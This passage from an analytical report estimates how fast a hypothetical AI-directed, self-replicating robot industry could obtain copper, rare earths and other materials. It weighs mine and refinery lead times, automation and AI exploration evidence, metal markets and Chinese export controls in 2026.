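A finished refinery can still stop if it runs out of a reagent. The Middle East supplies around a quarter of the world's sulphur, the raw material for most sulphuric acid, so the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made acid a bottleneck for refiners of copper, lithium and rare earths, according to the IEA.

The IEA mainly describes a surge in costs for acid users. Excelsior, the new Indonesian nickel plant, kept ramping up on sulphur it had bought before prices peaked, and in July it had enough to last through September (S&P Global). An HPAL plant needs roughly ten tonnes of sulphur per tonne of nickel, so at full output Excelsior would burn about 2,000 tonnes a day. Without that stock, or with a longer closure of the strait, it would have had to cut output during its ramp-up. Several aluminium smelters in the Gulf cut production, presumably because they depend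 on the strait for their alumina.

For the illustrative case, the risk depends on how the loop makes its copper. Three months' supply of acid for its rare earths would fit in one large tank, but leaching copper from oxide ore takes much more. If each tonne of ore used 10 to 20 kg of acid and the heaps gave up 70% of their copper, the assumed 50,000 tonnes of copper would need about 140,000 to 290,000 tonnes of acid a year. Three months' supply would then be 35,000 to 70,000 tonnes, more than a small group could easily buy in a shortage. The group could instead store solid sulphur, which weighs a third as much as the acid it makes and can be piled on the ground, but would then need a plant to burn it.

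### What a newcomer could run in three years

This section measures lead time from the decision to build and assumes that the newcomer has money, a site with power, and a licence for a standard process, and is its own customer. The IEA notes that buyers in high-tech industries certify materials only after slow process optimisation, and this requirement has closed plants. REC Silicon restarted a polysilicon plant at Moses Lake, Washington, in late 2023 and shut production down at the end of 2024, after its silicon failed a customer's purity test. A self-replicating industry could use slightly impure silicon in its own solar panels and make up for the lost efficiency with more panels, but it could not use that silicon in chips.

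A direct-reduction plant for steel can be built in time if a gas pipeline is nearby. The Ohio plant in the table took about two and a half years, including a pause for the pandemic, and the illustrative case needs one about a quarter the size. A furnace for ordinary silicon is simpler still. A plant for leaching and electrowinning copper can be small and simple, so it should also be ready in time if the mine is already open. An aluminium smelter could be finished just in time if it uses bought alumina and the transformers arrive on schedule.

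Solar-grade polysilicon is a borderline case. A team that had already run a Chinese plant might make it work, but the record of newcomers elsewhere gives little reason to expect success. A plant that purifies furnace silicon without chlorine would be a safer first project.

A group starting from scratch would probably not get NdPr separation working within the three years, though it would miss by less than the ramp-up curves suggest. In 2024, its first full year, MP Materials made about 1,300 tonnes at Mountain Pass, only a fifth of design capacity. The illustrative case needs 1,050 tonnes. A group could therefore build a plant several times too large and run it badly, using more steel, solvent and acid to save time. But MP Materials began with Molycorp's buildings and a working mine, and a newcomer would also have to design its separation around an ore it had only recently tested, so four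 to five years is a more reasonable estimate.

Designing and building a copper smelter or an alumina refinery takes more than three years. Emirates Global Aluminium's alumina refinery in Abu Dhabi, which opened in 2019, took about four years to build. Plants for chip-grade silicon, separated dysprosium and terbium, and high-purity gallium would take longer, because few companies supply the equipment and even experienced producers are slow to reach the required purity. A newcomer would need to use other companies' refineries for these materials. Copper smelters, at least, have spare capacity, since those outside China ran at less than 70% of capacity in 2025.

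## What automation can shorten

The lead times above come from mines and refineries that people designed, built and ran, so a self-replicating industry directed by AI and staffed by robots might open its own faster. The time saved would depend on what limits each step. AI engineers could cut a year-long feasibility study to weeks, and extra trucks would speed up stripping the rock off an ore body, but neither would make acid seep faster through a heap of ore or get a permit through the courts sooner.

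Suppose automation can do a share p of a project's lead time s times as fast, and the rest stays the same. Then

new lead time = old lead time × (1 − p + p ÷ s)

If p, the share of project time that automation can speed up, is 60%, a tenfold speed-up shortens a six-year project to 2.8 years, and a hundredfold speed-up shortens it only to 2.4. Past a certain point, the project's length depends much more on p than on the speed of the robots.

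### Driverless trucks, trains and mills

Rio Tinto has run driverless haul trucks in the Pilbara, the iron-ore region of Western Australia, since 2008. It estimates that in 2017 each one worked about 700 hours more than a truck with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less. Fortescue, which also mines in the Pilbara, reported a productivity gain of about 30% from its driverless trucks. In 2025 the Chinese power company Huaneng began using 100 driverless electric trucks at its Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia. Huawei, which supplied the network, claims they do about 20% more work than trucks with drivers. BHP reported that driverless rigs drilled blast holes about a quarter faster. All these figures come from owners or suppliers.

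The extra 700 hours are only 8% of a year. The gain is small because mines already ran their trucks day and night with drivers in shifts, so automation mostly removes meal breaks and shift changes. Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains also save little time. A round trip takes around 40 hours, and eliminating driver changes saves a little over one. Rio Tinto announced the trains in 2012 for completion in 2015, but they were not fully in service until 2019, at nearly twice the planned cost.

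The Kiruna iron mine in Sweden has used driverless trains underground since the 1970s. At many newer mines, operators steer the loaders from the surface, so loading can continue while the fumes clear after a blast, when people would have to stay out. This can recover a few hours of work a day.

In mills and furnaces, AI mostly chooses settings. At the Bagdad copper mine in Arizona, Freeport-McMoRan used a model trained on the mill's records to recommend settings to the operators. The mill then processed about 10% more ore a day, and its copper recovery rose by about one percentage point. The Korean steelmaker POSCO reported about 240 tonnes more iron a day, roughly 5%, from a blast furnace under AI control.

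These gains came at mines and plants that already existed. A better test of lead time is Gudai-Darri, a Pilbara iron mine that Rio Tinto designed from the start for driverless trucks, drills and trains. The company approved it in November 2018 and produced the first ore in June 2022, about half a year late. That took more than three and a half years, while S&P Global found that construction takes 2.3 years on average. The pandemic and a new rail line explain some of the difference, but nothing suggests that the driverless equipment saved time.

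In the illustrative case, the mine's own fleet would take 14 months to clear the pit. Fortescue's 30% gain from driverless trucks would cut this to 11 months, and doubling the number of trucks would cut it to seven. A self-replicating industry would therefore save more time by building trucks than by removing drivers.

Better control of an existing mill, as at Bagdad, also saves time because it produces extra copper without a new mine. Freeport-McMoRan estimated that similar work across its American mines could add about as much copper as a new mill that would take eight to ten years to build. But a loop can make this gain only once, and 10% more copper is about seven weeks' growth for a loop that doubles every year.

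### How AI chooses where to drill

AI companies promise larger savings in exploration. AZoM summarises a survey by Taghipour and colleagues, not yet peer-reviewed, that divides exploration into three scales. Explorers pick a region hundreds of kilometres across, narrow it to targets within a district tens of kilometres across, and then drill prospects about a kilometre wide.

Most of the AI is used at the district scale. A prospectivity model divides the map into cells and combines the known data for each one, such as rock type, magnetism, gravity and metals in the soil. It scores each cell by comparing it with cells that hold known deposits, and geologists drill the high scorers. These models have little training data. *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data* (2026) puts a typical dataset at a few hundred to a few thousand samples, clustered where people have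 already looked, so a cell labelled empty may be one that nobody has drilled.

The reported accuracy of models that predict where ore lies is often too high because deposits come in clusters. Many randomly chosen test cells lie next to a training deposit, so a model can score well by predicting ore near known deposits. *Korzhinskii-Net* (2026), a test on six Russian ore provinces, uses several controls to reduce this bias.

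*MineTRACE* (2026) ranks sites in Western Australia and reports the chance that a known deposit scores higher than a comparison site, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Nickel scored 0.946 against sites that hold other metals, and 0.917 in a harder test where the model trained on the south of the state and was tested on the north. Cobalt fell from 0.929 to 0.805 in the harder test. Copper, the metal the loop needs most from new mines, was one of two metals whose scores dropped substantially in the north.

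Most targets are barren even when a model scores well. Suppose one cell in 10,000 holds a deposit, and the model flags 80% of those cells and 5% of the empty ones. About one flagged cell in 630 then holds a deposit. Drilling flagged cells would succeed about 16 times as often as drilling at random, but it would still fail hundreds of times for each success.

Other programs plan the drilling itself. Mern, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent prospector v2.0*, describe the one that KoBold Metals, a Californian exploration company, used in Zambia. Geologists supply several hypotheses about what formed the ore, and the program gives each one a probability. After each hole it updates them:

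belief after the hole ∝ probability of the hole's result × belief before the hole

If two hypotheses start out equally likely, and a thick layer of ore has a 20% chance under one and 60% under the other, finding such a layer changes their probabilities to 25% and 75%. The program then chooses the hole with the highest expected profit over the whole campaign, taking into account what each possible result would reveal. It can also stop drilling and recommend either building the mine or abandoning the project. *Bayesian deep learning integration of geophysical and drilling data* (2026) describes a related method, credited to Scheidt and colleagues, that ranks each possible hole by how much it should reduce uncertainty about tonnage or grade.

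Mern and colleagues tested their program on 17 simulated deposits against a fixed grid of 36 holes. The program made the right decision as often as the grid did, with fewer than half as many holes. In one example, the geologists' list of hypotheses left out the true one, and the program rejected a very profitable deposit. The remedy is to add the hypothesis that the drilling results are random noise. If noise explains the results better than every geological hypothesis does, the whole list must be wrong, and people have to think of new hypotheses. Newer AI models may be able to help.

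The comparison favors the program in some respects. The simulated deposits follow the same simple rules as the program's hypotheses, and grid drilling had to finish all 36 holes before a decision could be made. Four of the five authors worked for KoBold or for Terra AI, which sells exploration software.

A bigger problem for a loop with little time is that the program reduces the number of holes but may not reduce the total drilling time. Suppose each hole is 1,700 metres deep and a rig drills 40 metres a day. One hole then takes six weeks, and nine holes drilled in sequence, each placed after seeing the last result, take a year. Twelve rigs could drill the whole 36-hole grid in 18 weeks. The program can plan for several rigs, but when they drill at the same time, fewer results are available to guide the placement of each hole. The more rigs and robots a loop has, the less it gains from choosing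 each hole carefully inside a known deposit.

AI can also get more information from existing drill holes. Fleet Space Technologies' *AI trained on ten million synthetic Earths outperforms conventional copper estimates* (2026), a company press release, reports a test at the Valeriano project in Chile. On drill holes held back from the model, its error in predicting copper grade was 38% lower than that of kriging, the standard method of estimating grade between holes. If error falls inversely with the square root of the number of holes, kriging would need about 2.6 times as many holes to match the model. The model also used seismic and electromagnetic surveys, while kriging used only drilling data, so the surveys may account for some of the gain.

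### What the AI explorers have found

KoBold's main project is Mingomba, a copper deposit in Zambia that was already well known as the Lubambe Extension. Mining Weekly's *Lubambe extension project, Zambia* reports the former owner's estimate, from around 2021, of 235 million tonnes at 3.65% copper. KoBold agreed to pay the owners $115 million and to spend $35 million on exploration, according to Mining Technology. Semafor's *AI-driven copper mine in Zambia breaks ground* (2026) reports that AI helped find a previously unknown body of concentrated ore there. After about 50,000 metres of drilling under KoBold, InvestMETS's *New investors take KoBold backing to $1b* puts the resource at about 247 million tonnes at 3.64%, but warns that details are limited.

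That raises the copper in the deposit by 5%, from 8.6 to 9.0 million tonnes. The drilling may also have shown where the richest ore lies, which would be valuable because miners could start there. Calling Mingomba an AI discovery overstates AI's role, since Mern and colleagues claim only that it helped to characterise the deposit.

KoBold's Zambian copper project is also running later than its previous owner's plan, in which AI had no part. The previous owner had planned to start building in 2023 and producing in about 2028. KoBold acquired the project in December 2022 and broke ground in May 2026. Miningmx's *KoBold breaks ground on giant Zambia copper mine* (2026) reports that it did so before the engineering studies were complete, and that KoBold has never brought a mine into production. That March, the company was still seeking permits and planned to start sinking the shaft in early 2027,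 with production in the early 2030s (Miningmx's *KoBold starts development of Zambia copper project*). The two plans are not quite comparable, because KoBold's mine would be larger, producing 300,000 tonnes of copper a year instead of 160,000.

KoBold says that Mingomba went from discovery to development in about five years, according to Ajao's *KoBold Metals uses AI to hunt Africa's critical minerals*. That figure depends on what counts as discovery, because the previous owner had already measured the deposit. In *Market Announcement-Mingomba* (2023), ZCCM-IH, the Zambian state's partner in the project, allowed three years for initial exploration and three more if the results were good. The project broke ground after three and a half years, so it may have saved more than two years against that schedule, partly by overlapping the studies with construction.

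KoBold is still exploring in the Democratic Republic of Congo. *KoBold's AI Is Reading Colonial-Era Drill Logs to Find Lithium* (Whitehead, 2026) describes geologists in the bush with tablets connected to an AI system, which also reads old drilling records. AI should save significant time on the slow clerical work of reading archives, but people still have to walk the ground to collect about 2,000 soil samples a week.

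Earth AI, another Californian company, has a more convincing claim to a new find. finanzen.at's *AI strikes copper-gold where explorers gave up in 1969* (2026) reports that the company's model flagged a copper and gold zone at Fontenoy in Australia in January, and rigs were drilling five weeks later. Explorers had drilled the zone in 1969 and 1997 and dismissed it as small and scattered. By November the company had drilled 13,600 metres and traced the metal along about three kilometres, but it had no resource estimate. It averaged about 50 metres a day, which one or two rigs could manage, so more rigs would have made the work much faster. Earth AI wants to turn its best finds into permitted mines in under three years but has not yet done so.

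### Hit rates without an audit

Earth AI claimed a 75% success rate in exploration, against an industry average below 1%, according to the University of Utah's *Secret weapon in the race to mine more minerals* (2025). It had earlier claimed one in eight, against one in 200 for the industry (Mugglehead). A speaker quoted by AusIMM, the Australasian mining institute, puts the base rate at one in a thousand, but counts only prospects that become viable mines, whereas a company can count a drill hole that hits metal as a success. No deposit on Earth AI's list is a mine, so its success rate by the speaker's measure is still zero.

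Three successes in four attempts is a 75% success rate, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. To measure the benefit properly, someone would have to list the targets in advance, drill some chosen by the AI and some chosen by geologists, and count the results by the same standard. No such audit appears to have been published by late 2026. Mern and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the success rate of prospectivity maps was poorly documented.

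Rajive Ganguli, a professor of mining engineering at the University of Utah, says that many "AI discoveries" happen in areas geologists already knew, and that the methods work less well where data are scarce. Mingomba and Fontenoy are both in areas geologists already knew.

Industry totals do not yet show a boom in exploration either. The IEA reports that exploration spending fell by more than 10% in 2025, although more venture capital went to AI for mining. S&P Global (2026) counted 56,015 drill holes at 1,244 projects, up from a multi-year low, but much of the new money went to developing known deposits. These totals are weak evidence against AI's usefulness in exploration, because discoveries often take years to appear in the statistics.

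A better exploration hit rate would help a robot industry less than it would help a mining company, because the industry could start on known deposits and would need new discoveries only after it had doubled several times.

### Steps that more labour does not remove

Deep ore needs a shaft, and only a few machines fit at the bottom of one. Crews drill, blast, wait for the fumes to clear, hoist out the rock and line the walls, typically advancing 45 to 90 metres a month. At 60 metres a month, a shaft to Mingomba's depth of about 1,700 metres would take 28 months. Resolution's deepest shaft in Arizona, about 2,100 metres, took more than six years in hot, wet rock. Robots could skip the wait for fumes and the shift changes, which might save a quarter of the time. A sloping tunnel down to Mingomba would be about 12 kilometres long and would take longer than the shaft. Boring machines can replace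 blasting but have worked mainly in softer rock. The surest way to avoid the shaft is to mine poorer ore near the surface, which takes more energy and machines.

Heap leaching takes two to six months for oxide copper ore, and a year or more for some sulphides, because acid has to seep into each lump of rock. This delays only the first copper, since later heaps overlap. Grinding the ore and stirring it with acid in tanks takes about a day. If grinding takes 15 kWh per tonne of ore, and the tanks recover 85% of the copper from 0.5% ore, grinding uses about 3.5 MWh per tonne of copper. At the assumed output of 50,000 tonnes a year, that adds 6% to the electricity the loop uses for its metals and silicon. The tanks also need more acid and a dam to hold the leftover mud.

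Old tailings do not even need grinding. Reuters' *Zambia's KCM signs $498m deal with Chinese firm for copper recovery plant* (2026) describes a plant at Chingola that will leach 70,000 tonnes of copper a year from existing mine waste, more than the illustrative case needs. The plant needs no shaft and will cost about $7,100 per tonne of yearly output, slightly less than KoBold's estimate for Mingomba.

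Much of the world's lithium comes from brine that producers pump into ponds and leave to evaporate in the sun for 12 to 18 months. Direct extraction captures the lithium on a resin or other sorbent in hours, and a few plants in Argentina and China already use it. It needs more equipment and electricity than ponds do, and often more fresh water, and it has to be tested on each brine. A self-replicating industry could also get lithium from hard rock, which needs no ponds but does need a kiln at around 1,000°C.

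Engineers rate concrete by its strength after 28 days, but it reaches about two-thirds of that in a week, and crews usually keep building on it in the meantime. Hot curing and fast-hardening cement can give enough strength in a day, but these methods use more cement and heat. Thick foundations, such as those under grinding mills, can crack if the core gets much hotter than the surface, so they need cooling. Precast blocks and steel frames avoid most of the wait, and concrete should rarely delay a well-planned site.

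Automation could shorten some tests on variable ore more than others. A flotation test takes minutes, so a robotic laboratory could run thousands and finish within weeks of receiving the drill cores. A leaching test simulates the heap in a tall column and takes as long as the heap does. The laboratory could run 500 columns at once to cover the whole deposit, but it would still wait six months for the results. A group could build the plant before the tests finish and make every part oversized, but this would use extra steel and risk the slow ramp-up typical of poorly tested plants.

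Groundwater levels change with the seasons, so a proper record covers at least one wet and one dry season, and regulators often ask for two years. Pumping tests take days or weeks and show how easily water moves through the rock, which is most of what an engineer needs to size the pumps. Where the state allows it, mining could start after these tests alone, with spare pumps. The risk is flooding, which stopped Kamoa-Kakula in 2025. Mingomba is also in very wet ground.

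### Testing the optimists' argument

Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock work to triple working hours. That holds for a single worker on a 40-hour week, but large mines and refineries already run day and night, and Rio Tinto's 700 extra hours fall far short of tripling. The factor is more realistic for building sites and engineering offices, which usually work one or two shifts. Most of a mine's lead time comes before construction, though, and much of it is waiting. Terra AI's chief executive says its software could halve the 17 years an average mine takes. But better maps of the rock cannot shorten the wait for a permit, which Ganguli says often takes 10 to 15 years in the United States. He considers permits a bigger obstacle than technology.

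According to the same note, AI directing human workers will multiply physical output about tenfold before robots take over, through better workers, better organisation and more people in manual jobs. A mine limited by its mill or shaft could not achieve most of that gain. The mill at Bagdad gained about 10%, though its equipment was unchanged and the recommendations it received were far from superhuman.

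Running many projects in parallel is a stronger argument. It does not speed up any one mine, but it improves the chance that one of them is quick. In the hypothetical industry described earlier, with lead times spread evenly between 5 and 25 years, a single mine takes 15 years on average. The quickest of n mines takes

5 + 20 ÷ (n + 1)

years on average, which is nine years for four mines and seven for nine. The other mines are not wasted, because a loop that doubled every year would need all nine within about three years of starting to use the first. The formula assumes that the delays are unrelated. Nine mines in one country could all stop after a single court ruling, and at around $8,000 per tonne of yearly output, nine mines of the size the illustrative case needs would cost about $3.6 billion. A state could pay that easily, but many small groups could not.

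The argument for using poorer ore also holds up fairly well, because the group could open some of the stalled, unprofitable projects and skip years of exploration and study. Going from 0.5% to 0.25% copper adds about 36 GJ per tonne of metal by the Freeport-McMoRan figures. For 50,000 tonnes a year, that is a steady 57 MW, or 8% of the electricity and fuel the loop uses for its main materials. The extra trucks and mills would be a bigger burden than the energy. Poorer ore helps less with rare earths, since separation is the harder part.

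Optimists also assume that AI will have the skills of the people it replaces. Cotra and Lee debate what would happen if everyone in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. Lee thinks restarting the plants could take decades. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI to do that work because doing so is profitable, or that a generally capable AI could learn it by trial and error. For refineries, the record of the nickel plants supports both views, since Ramu was slow and its Indonesian copies were quick. AI systems could share such knowledge instantly, but a robot industry attempting a process for the first time would still have to wait for the plant to respond to each change.

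Full automation might cut the time to first output to between one and a half and two years for a shallow copper deposit that is already drilled and has permission to build. That would be about as fast as the fastest mines people have built, but without needing their unusually rich ore. A deposit as deep as Mingomba's would take three to four years.

The table gives a plausible time for each step if AI and robots did all the planning and labour and the loop could make or buy enough machines. Unless otherwise stated, it assumes that laws stay the same. The last column gives the confidence in each time. Many steps overlap, so adding the times does not give the total lead time.

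| Step | What mainly sets its length | Usual time | Plausible time under full automation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a deposit | Geology, number of rigs | 4 to more than 10 years | 1 to 5 years; none if the deposit is already known | Low |
| Drilling it out | Number of rigs | 2 to 5 years | 4 to 12 months | Medium |
| Studies and design | Planning | about 2 years | 1 to 3 months once the data are in | Medium |
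| Flotation tests | Labour | 6 to 18 months | 1 to 3 months | Medium |
| Leaching tests | Chemistry | 6 to 12 months | 6 to 12 months | High |
| Groundwater record | Seasons | 1 to 2 years | 1 year; weeks with spare pumps and more risk | High |
| Permits | Consent | 2 to 10 years | 2 to 10 years; months if the state wants the mine | Medium |
| Stripping an open pit | Number of trucks | 12 to 18 months | 3 to 6 months | Medium |
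| Sinking a 1,000-metre shaft | Space and rock | 1.5 to 3 years | 1 to 2 years | Medium |
| Building the mill and dam | Machines and labour | 2 to 2.5 years | 9 to 15 months | Low |
| Hardening of heavy foundations | Chemistry | 1 to 4 weeks | 1 to 7 days | High |
| First copper from oxide ore | Chemistry | 2 to 6 months in heaps | 2 to 6 months in heaps; about a day in tanks | High |
| Lithium from brine | Evaporation | 12 to 18 months | 12 to 18 months in ponds; hours by direct extraction | Medium |
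| Standard refinery, from design to first output | Machines and labour | 3 to 5 years | 1 to 2 years | Low |
| Refinery ramp-up | Chemistry and know-how | 1 to 5 years | 6 months to 2 years | Low |

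## Buying materials or recycling scrap

Even a fully automated industry would need one and a half to two years to get copper from a shallow, well-studied deposit, and longer to get separated rare earths. A group could skip that wait by buying metal from existing producers or melting scrap. Bought metal usually arrives within weeks or months, but the supply depends on the sellers and the governments that regulate them.

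Cost alone would not stop a small loop from buying all its materials. Suppose copper costs $12 a kilogram, aluminium $3, steel $0.70, solar-grade silicon $20 and magnets $100. At these round prices, the 643 kg per robot in the illustrative case would cost $1,690, or about $1.7 billion a year if a million robots were built annually. If every price tripled, each robot would cost about $3,400 more. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a robot's work could be worth $240,000 a year, and at that rate the robot would earn back the extra cost in about five days.

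### Markets for steel, aluminium and copper

Copper and aluminium trade on the London Metal Exchange in 25-tonne lots. The seller of a lot hands over a warrant, a document that gives ownership of particular metal in a particular warehouse. Independent companies run the warehouses, and the exchange approves them. The loop's assumed copper supply of 50,000 tonnes a year would be 2,000 lots. In recent years exchange warehouses worldwide have held between about 200,000 and a million tonnes of copper, so a year's supply would be about 5 to 25 percent of the stock.

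Few factories rely on the exchange for regular deliveries, because the seller chooses the brand and the warehouse, which may be on another continent. Collecting the metal can also be slow. In 2014 buyers waited more than 600 days for aluminium from warehouses in Detroit, and the exchange later tightened its rules on queues.

Most factories buy metal under yearly contracts with producers. Each contract fixes the tonnage and sets the price at the exchange's average for the month of delivery, plus a premium for freight, insurance and local scarcity. A new customer can buy from traders at a higher premium until it has a contract.

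Steel has no single world price because mills make thousands of grades. Large buyers sign quarterly or yearly contracts with mills, and small ones buy from service centres, which are distributors that cut steel to size. Mills typically take five to ten weeks to fill an order. Roughly a quarter of the world's steel is exported, so a buyer refused by one country's mills can try many others.

A large new buyer raises the price for everyone. A rough formula for small changes is

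price rise = extra demand ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

where the extra demand is a percentage of the market, and the elasticities are the percentages by which production rises and other buyers cut back when the price goes up by 1%. If the two add up to 0.3 within a year, the illustrative case would raise the copper price by about 0.6%. A loop that took 10% of the world's copper would raise it by about a third. The LessWrong commenter who expected a robot industry to drive up prices is therefore right about a large loop, but the effect of a small one would be lost in ordinary price movements. The IEA reports that copper, aluminium and tin prices rose by a third between January 2025 and April 2026, without any such loop.

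The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 also disrupted these markets. The Gulf had supplied just under 20% of the aluminium used in the United States and more than 10% of that used in the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Mexico, according to the IEA. Prices rose, but a loop that spends $240 per robot on aluminium could afford the increase.

### Markets for magnets, gallium and polysilicon

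Neodymium magnets are made to order, not traded on an exchange. A motor maker specifies the shape, coating and heat resistance, a magnet maker produces tooling and samples, and the motor maker tests the samples before placing a full order. This can take several months for a new design. The main producers outside China are a few Japanese companies, Vacuumschmelze in Germany and some new American factories. MP Materials promised magnets to General Motors and Apple before its factory was producing them in quantity.

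Prices for rare earths come largely from agencies that ask traders what they paid. The IEA says this lack of transparency makes it harder to manage long contracts and protect against price changes. Prices in small markets also move sharply. Of 20 strategic minerals the IEA examined, 75% had prices more volatile than oil's.

A few producers sell gallium to specialist refiners and traders, often in lots of a few hundred kilograms or less. The market is so small that a single large order can move the price.

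Polysilicon, the purified silicon used in solar cells, is closer to an ordinary commodity. Makers sell it to wafer companies under long contracts that fix the volume but let the price change monthly, and polysilicon futures have also traded in Guangzhou since December 2024. More than 90% of polysilicon comes from China. Under a 2021 law, US customs officers block anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, a major polysilicon region, unless the importer proves that no forced labour was involved.

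Some of these materials need an export licence. A Chinese exporter applies to the Ministry of Commerce with the sales contract and an end-user declaration. The foreign customer uses the declaration to name the final user, describe what the material is for and promise not to pass it on or change its use without permission. Officials have up to 45 working days to decide, so the licence can add about two months to a first order. The ministry also learns from the application who is using the material and how much.

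### Where the refineries are

China refines a far larger share of the world's minerals than it mines. The table gives its share of refined output in 2025. The figures are from the IEA, as reported by the Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT, in *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), except the one for gallium. That is a US Geological Survey estimate quoted in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), and it covers newly produced, low-purity metal.

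| Material | China's share of refining | Other refining countries |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 99% | Very small amounts elsewhere |
| Battery-grade graphite | 94% | Japan, South Korea |
| Magnet rare earths | 84% | Malaysia, United States |
| Cobalt | 76% | Finland, Japan, Canada |
| Lithium | 74% | Chile, Argentina |
| Copper | 47% | Chile, Japan, Democratic Republic of Congo |
| Nickel | 31% | Indonesia, the largest refiner |

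The nickel row understates Chinese influence, because Chinese-owned firms control about three-quarters of Indonesia's refining capacity. China also makes about half the world's steel and about three-fifths of its new aluminium, but large producers elsewhere sell both.

Rare earths are the one major group for which refining has become less concentrated. The top supplier's share fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to fall to 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on time. (BOFIT gives 84%, because of either rounding or slightly different data.) Magnet production is more concentrated than refining. In 2024 China made 94% of the world's sintered permanent magnets, up from about half in 2005.

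China mines between 2% and 8% of the world's copper, so its smelters depend in turn on ore from Chile, Peru and elsewhere. A robot industry in China could buy magnets domestically, but it would need foreign mines for copper.

### Chinese export controls in December 2026

China's controls on magnet metals and gallium fall under its rules for dual-use items, which are goods with both civilian and military uses. The table shows the status of these controls in December 2026.

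| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | Samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, their compounds, and magnets that contain them, for any country | In force |
| Expansion of October 2025 | Five more rare earths, some processing equipment and technology, some battery and graphite materials, and foreign products made with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
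| Ban on sales to the United States, December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for gallium, germanium and antimony | Sales to any country | In force |
| Military prohibition, December 2024 | All dual-use items for US military users or purposes | In force |

The five elements in the suspended expansion are holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Neither the expansion nor the April list includes neodymium or praseodymium, so the April rules affect the illustrative case mainly through the dysprosium in its magnets.

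China suspended the October expansion for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea in 2025. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension expired, the ministry extended it by two months, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November, the ministry similarly extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. When that ban applies, the ministry does not permit these sales "in principle", according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

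Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told VOA (2026) that China had extended a suspension but not dismantled its export control system. Exporters still need a licence to sell gallium abroad, as Mining Technology reported when the suspension began. The military prohibition also applies after export, barring companies in other countries from passing Chinese-made controlled magnets on to the US military, according to the German law firm GvW (2025).

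These rules have changed for reasons that had little to do with the buyers, so a robot company could lose its magnet supply over a dispute about tariffs or chips. China imposed the gallium ban in retaliation for American limits on chip exports, and the April 2025 licences followed new American tariffs. In January 2026 China tightened controls on dual-use goods for Japan. In June it put ten American companies on its export control list, including MP Materials, which was meant to reduce American dependence on Chinese rare earths.

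Other governments restrict sales too. The Democratic Republic of Congo introduced a quota on cobalt exports, and the IEA cites this as the main reason cobalt prices rose by about 130%. Mozambique has restricted trade in graphite, and Zimbabwe has restricted trade in lithium.

### Carmakers after April 2025

Magnet exports from China fell sharply in April and May 2025 while exporters waited for licences. Exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs figures. Carmakers in the United States and Europe struggled to find magnets, and some cut output or temporarily closed plants. Ford stopped its Explorer plant in Chicago for about a week, and Suzuki interrupted production of its Swift in Japan.

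The ministry then granted licences, and exports recovered over the following months, but the gap between European and Chinese prices remained. By early 2026 dysprosium, terbium and gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much.

The car plants stopped because they were missing a part, and high prices alone would not have stopped them. Rare earths make up about 40% of the cost of a magnet but less than 1% of the value of a car, and the IEA calculates that tripling their price would make a car 0.1% more expensive. In the illustrative case, the same increase would raise the cost of magnets by 80%, or $240 per robot. A robot can't be finished without its joint motors, so a loop that ran out of them would also stop, and every idle month would delay its next doubling.

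### Stockpiles and new suppliers since then

A stockpile would have covered a gap of two or three months. The IEA estimates that storing a year's worth of the rare earths and magnets that other countries import from China would cost a net $200 million a year. The figure for 11 high-risk materials together is under $900 million. Japan has kept a national stock of some rare metals since the 1980s, and in February 2026 the US government announced Project Vault, a stockpile of about $12 billion for manufacturers. But stockpiles did little to end the 2025 shortage, which eased when the ministry issued licences.

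New suppliers have helped, but slowly. The US Department of Defense guarantees MP Materials a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for NdPr for ten years. At that price, the 1.05 kg of oxide needed for each robot costs about $116, which a self-replicating robot industry could easily afford. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, warns that such support may make rare earths from outside China permanently more expensive than Chinese ones, according to BOFIT. Higher prices would matter more to a carmaker with thin profits than to a robot industry trying to grow quickly.

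Magnet factories are the main bottleneck in the new supply chain. According to the IEA, projects outside China could mine about 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year by 2035, but refine under 40,000 and turn only about 18,000 into metal, alloys and magnets. Magnets are about 30% rare earth, so 18,000 tonnes would make 60,000 tonnes of magnets, enough for 20 million robots a year if none went to cars or wind turbines. A group that had neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr) but no magnet factory would gain little from a new mine.

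An early December report suggests that the new supply is still too small. Sputnik's *Pentagon Intends to Allow Use of Chinese Critical Minerals Despite Official Ban* (2026) relays a Bloomberg story, based on unnamed sources, that the Pentagon has told contractors it will waive a ban on Chinese minerals due to take effect on 1 January 2027. This is a second-hand account from a Russian state outlet, and a waiver could be temporary. If the report is right, even buyers backed by the US government could not replace Chinese material in time.

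The other response is to use less. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan funded research into alternatives and magnets that use less rare earth. Its demand for rare earths is now 30% below the 2010 level, though the fall took years. A loop designing its own motors could cut its use faster, but the motors would be heavier or have to run at lower temperatures.

### Metal already in use

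By rough estimates, rich countries have 12 tonnes of steel, 500 kg of aluminium and 200 kg of copper per person in buildings, cars and cables. World averages are about a third of these amounts or less. Most of this metal is in use, so recyclers can get only what people discard each year.

Remelting scrap avoids having to remove oxygen and sulphur, which takes much of the energy used to make new metal. For copper, it also avoids mining and milling. The table compares the two routes, using the earlier figures for metal made from ore and adding electricity and fuel together. The figures for scrap are approximate and include sorting, melting and casting or rolling. The last column is a rough judgement.

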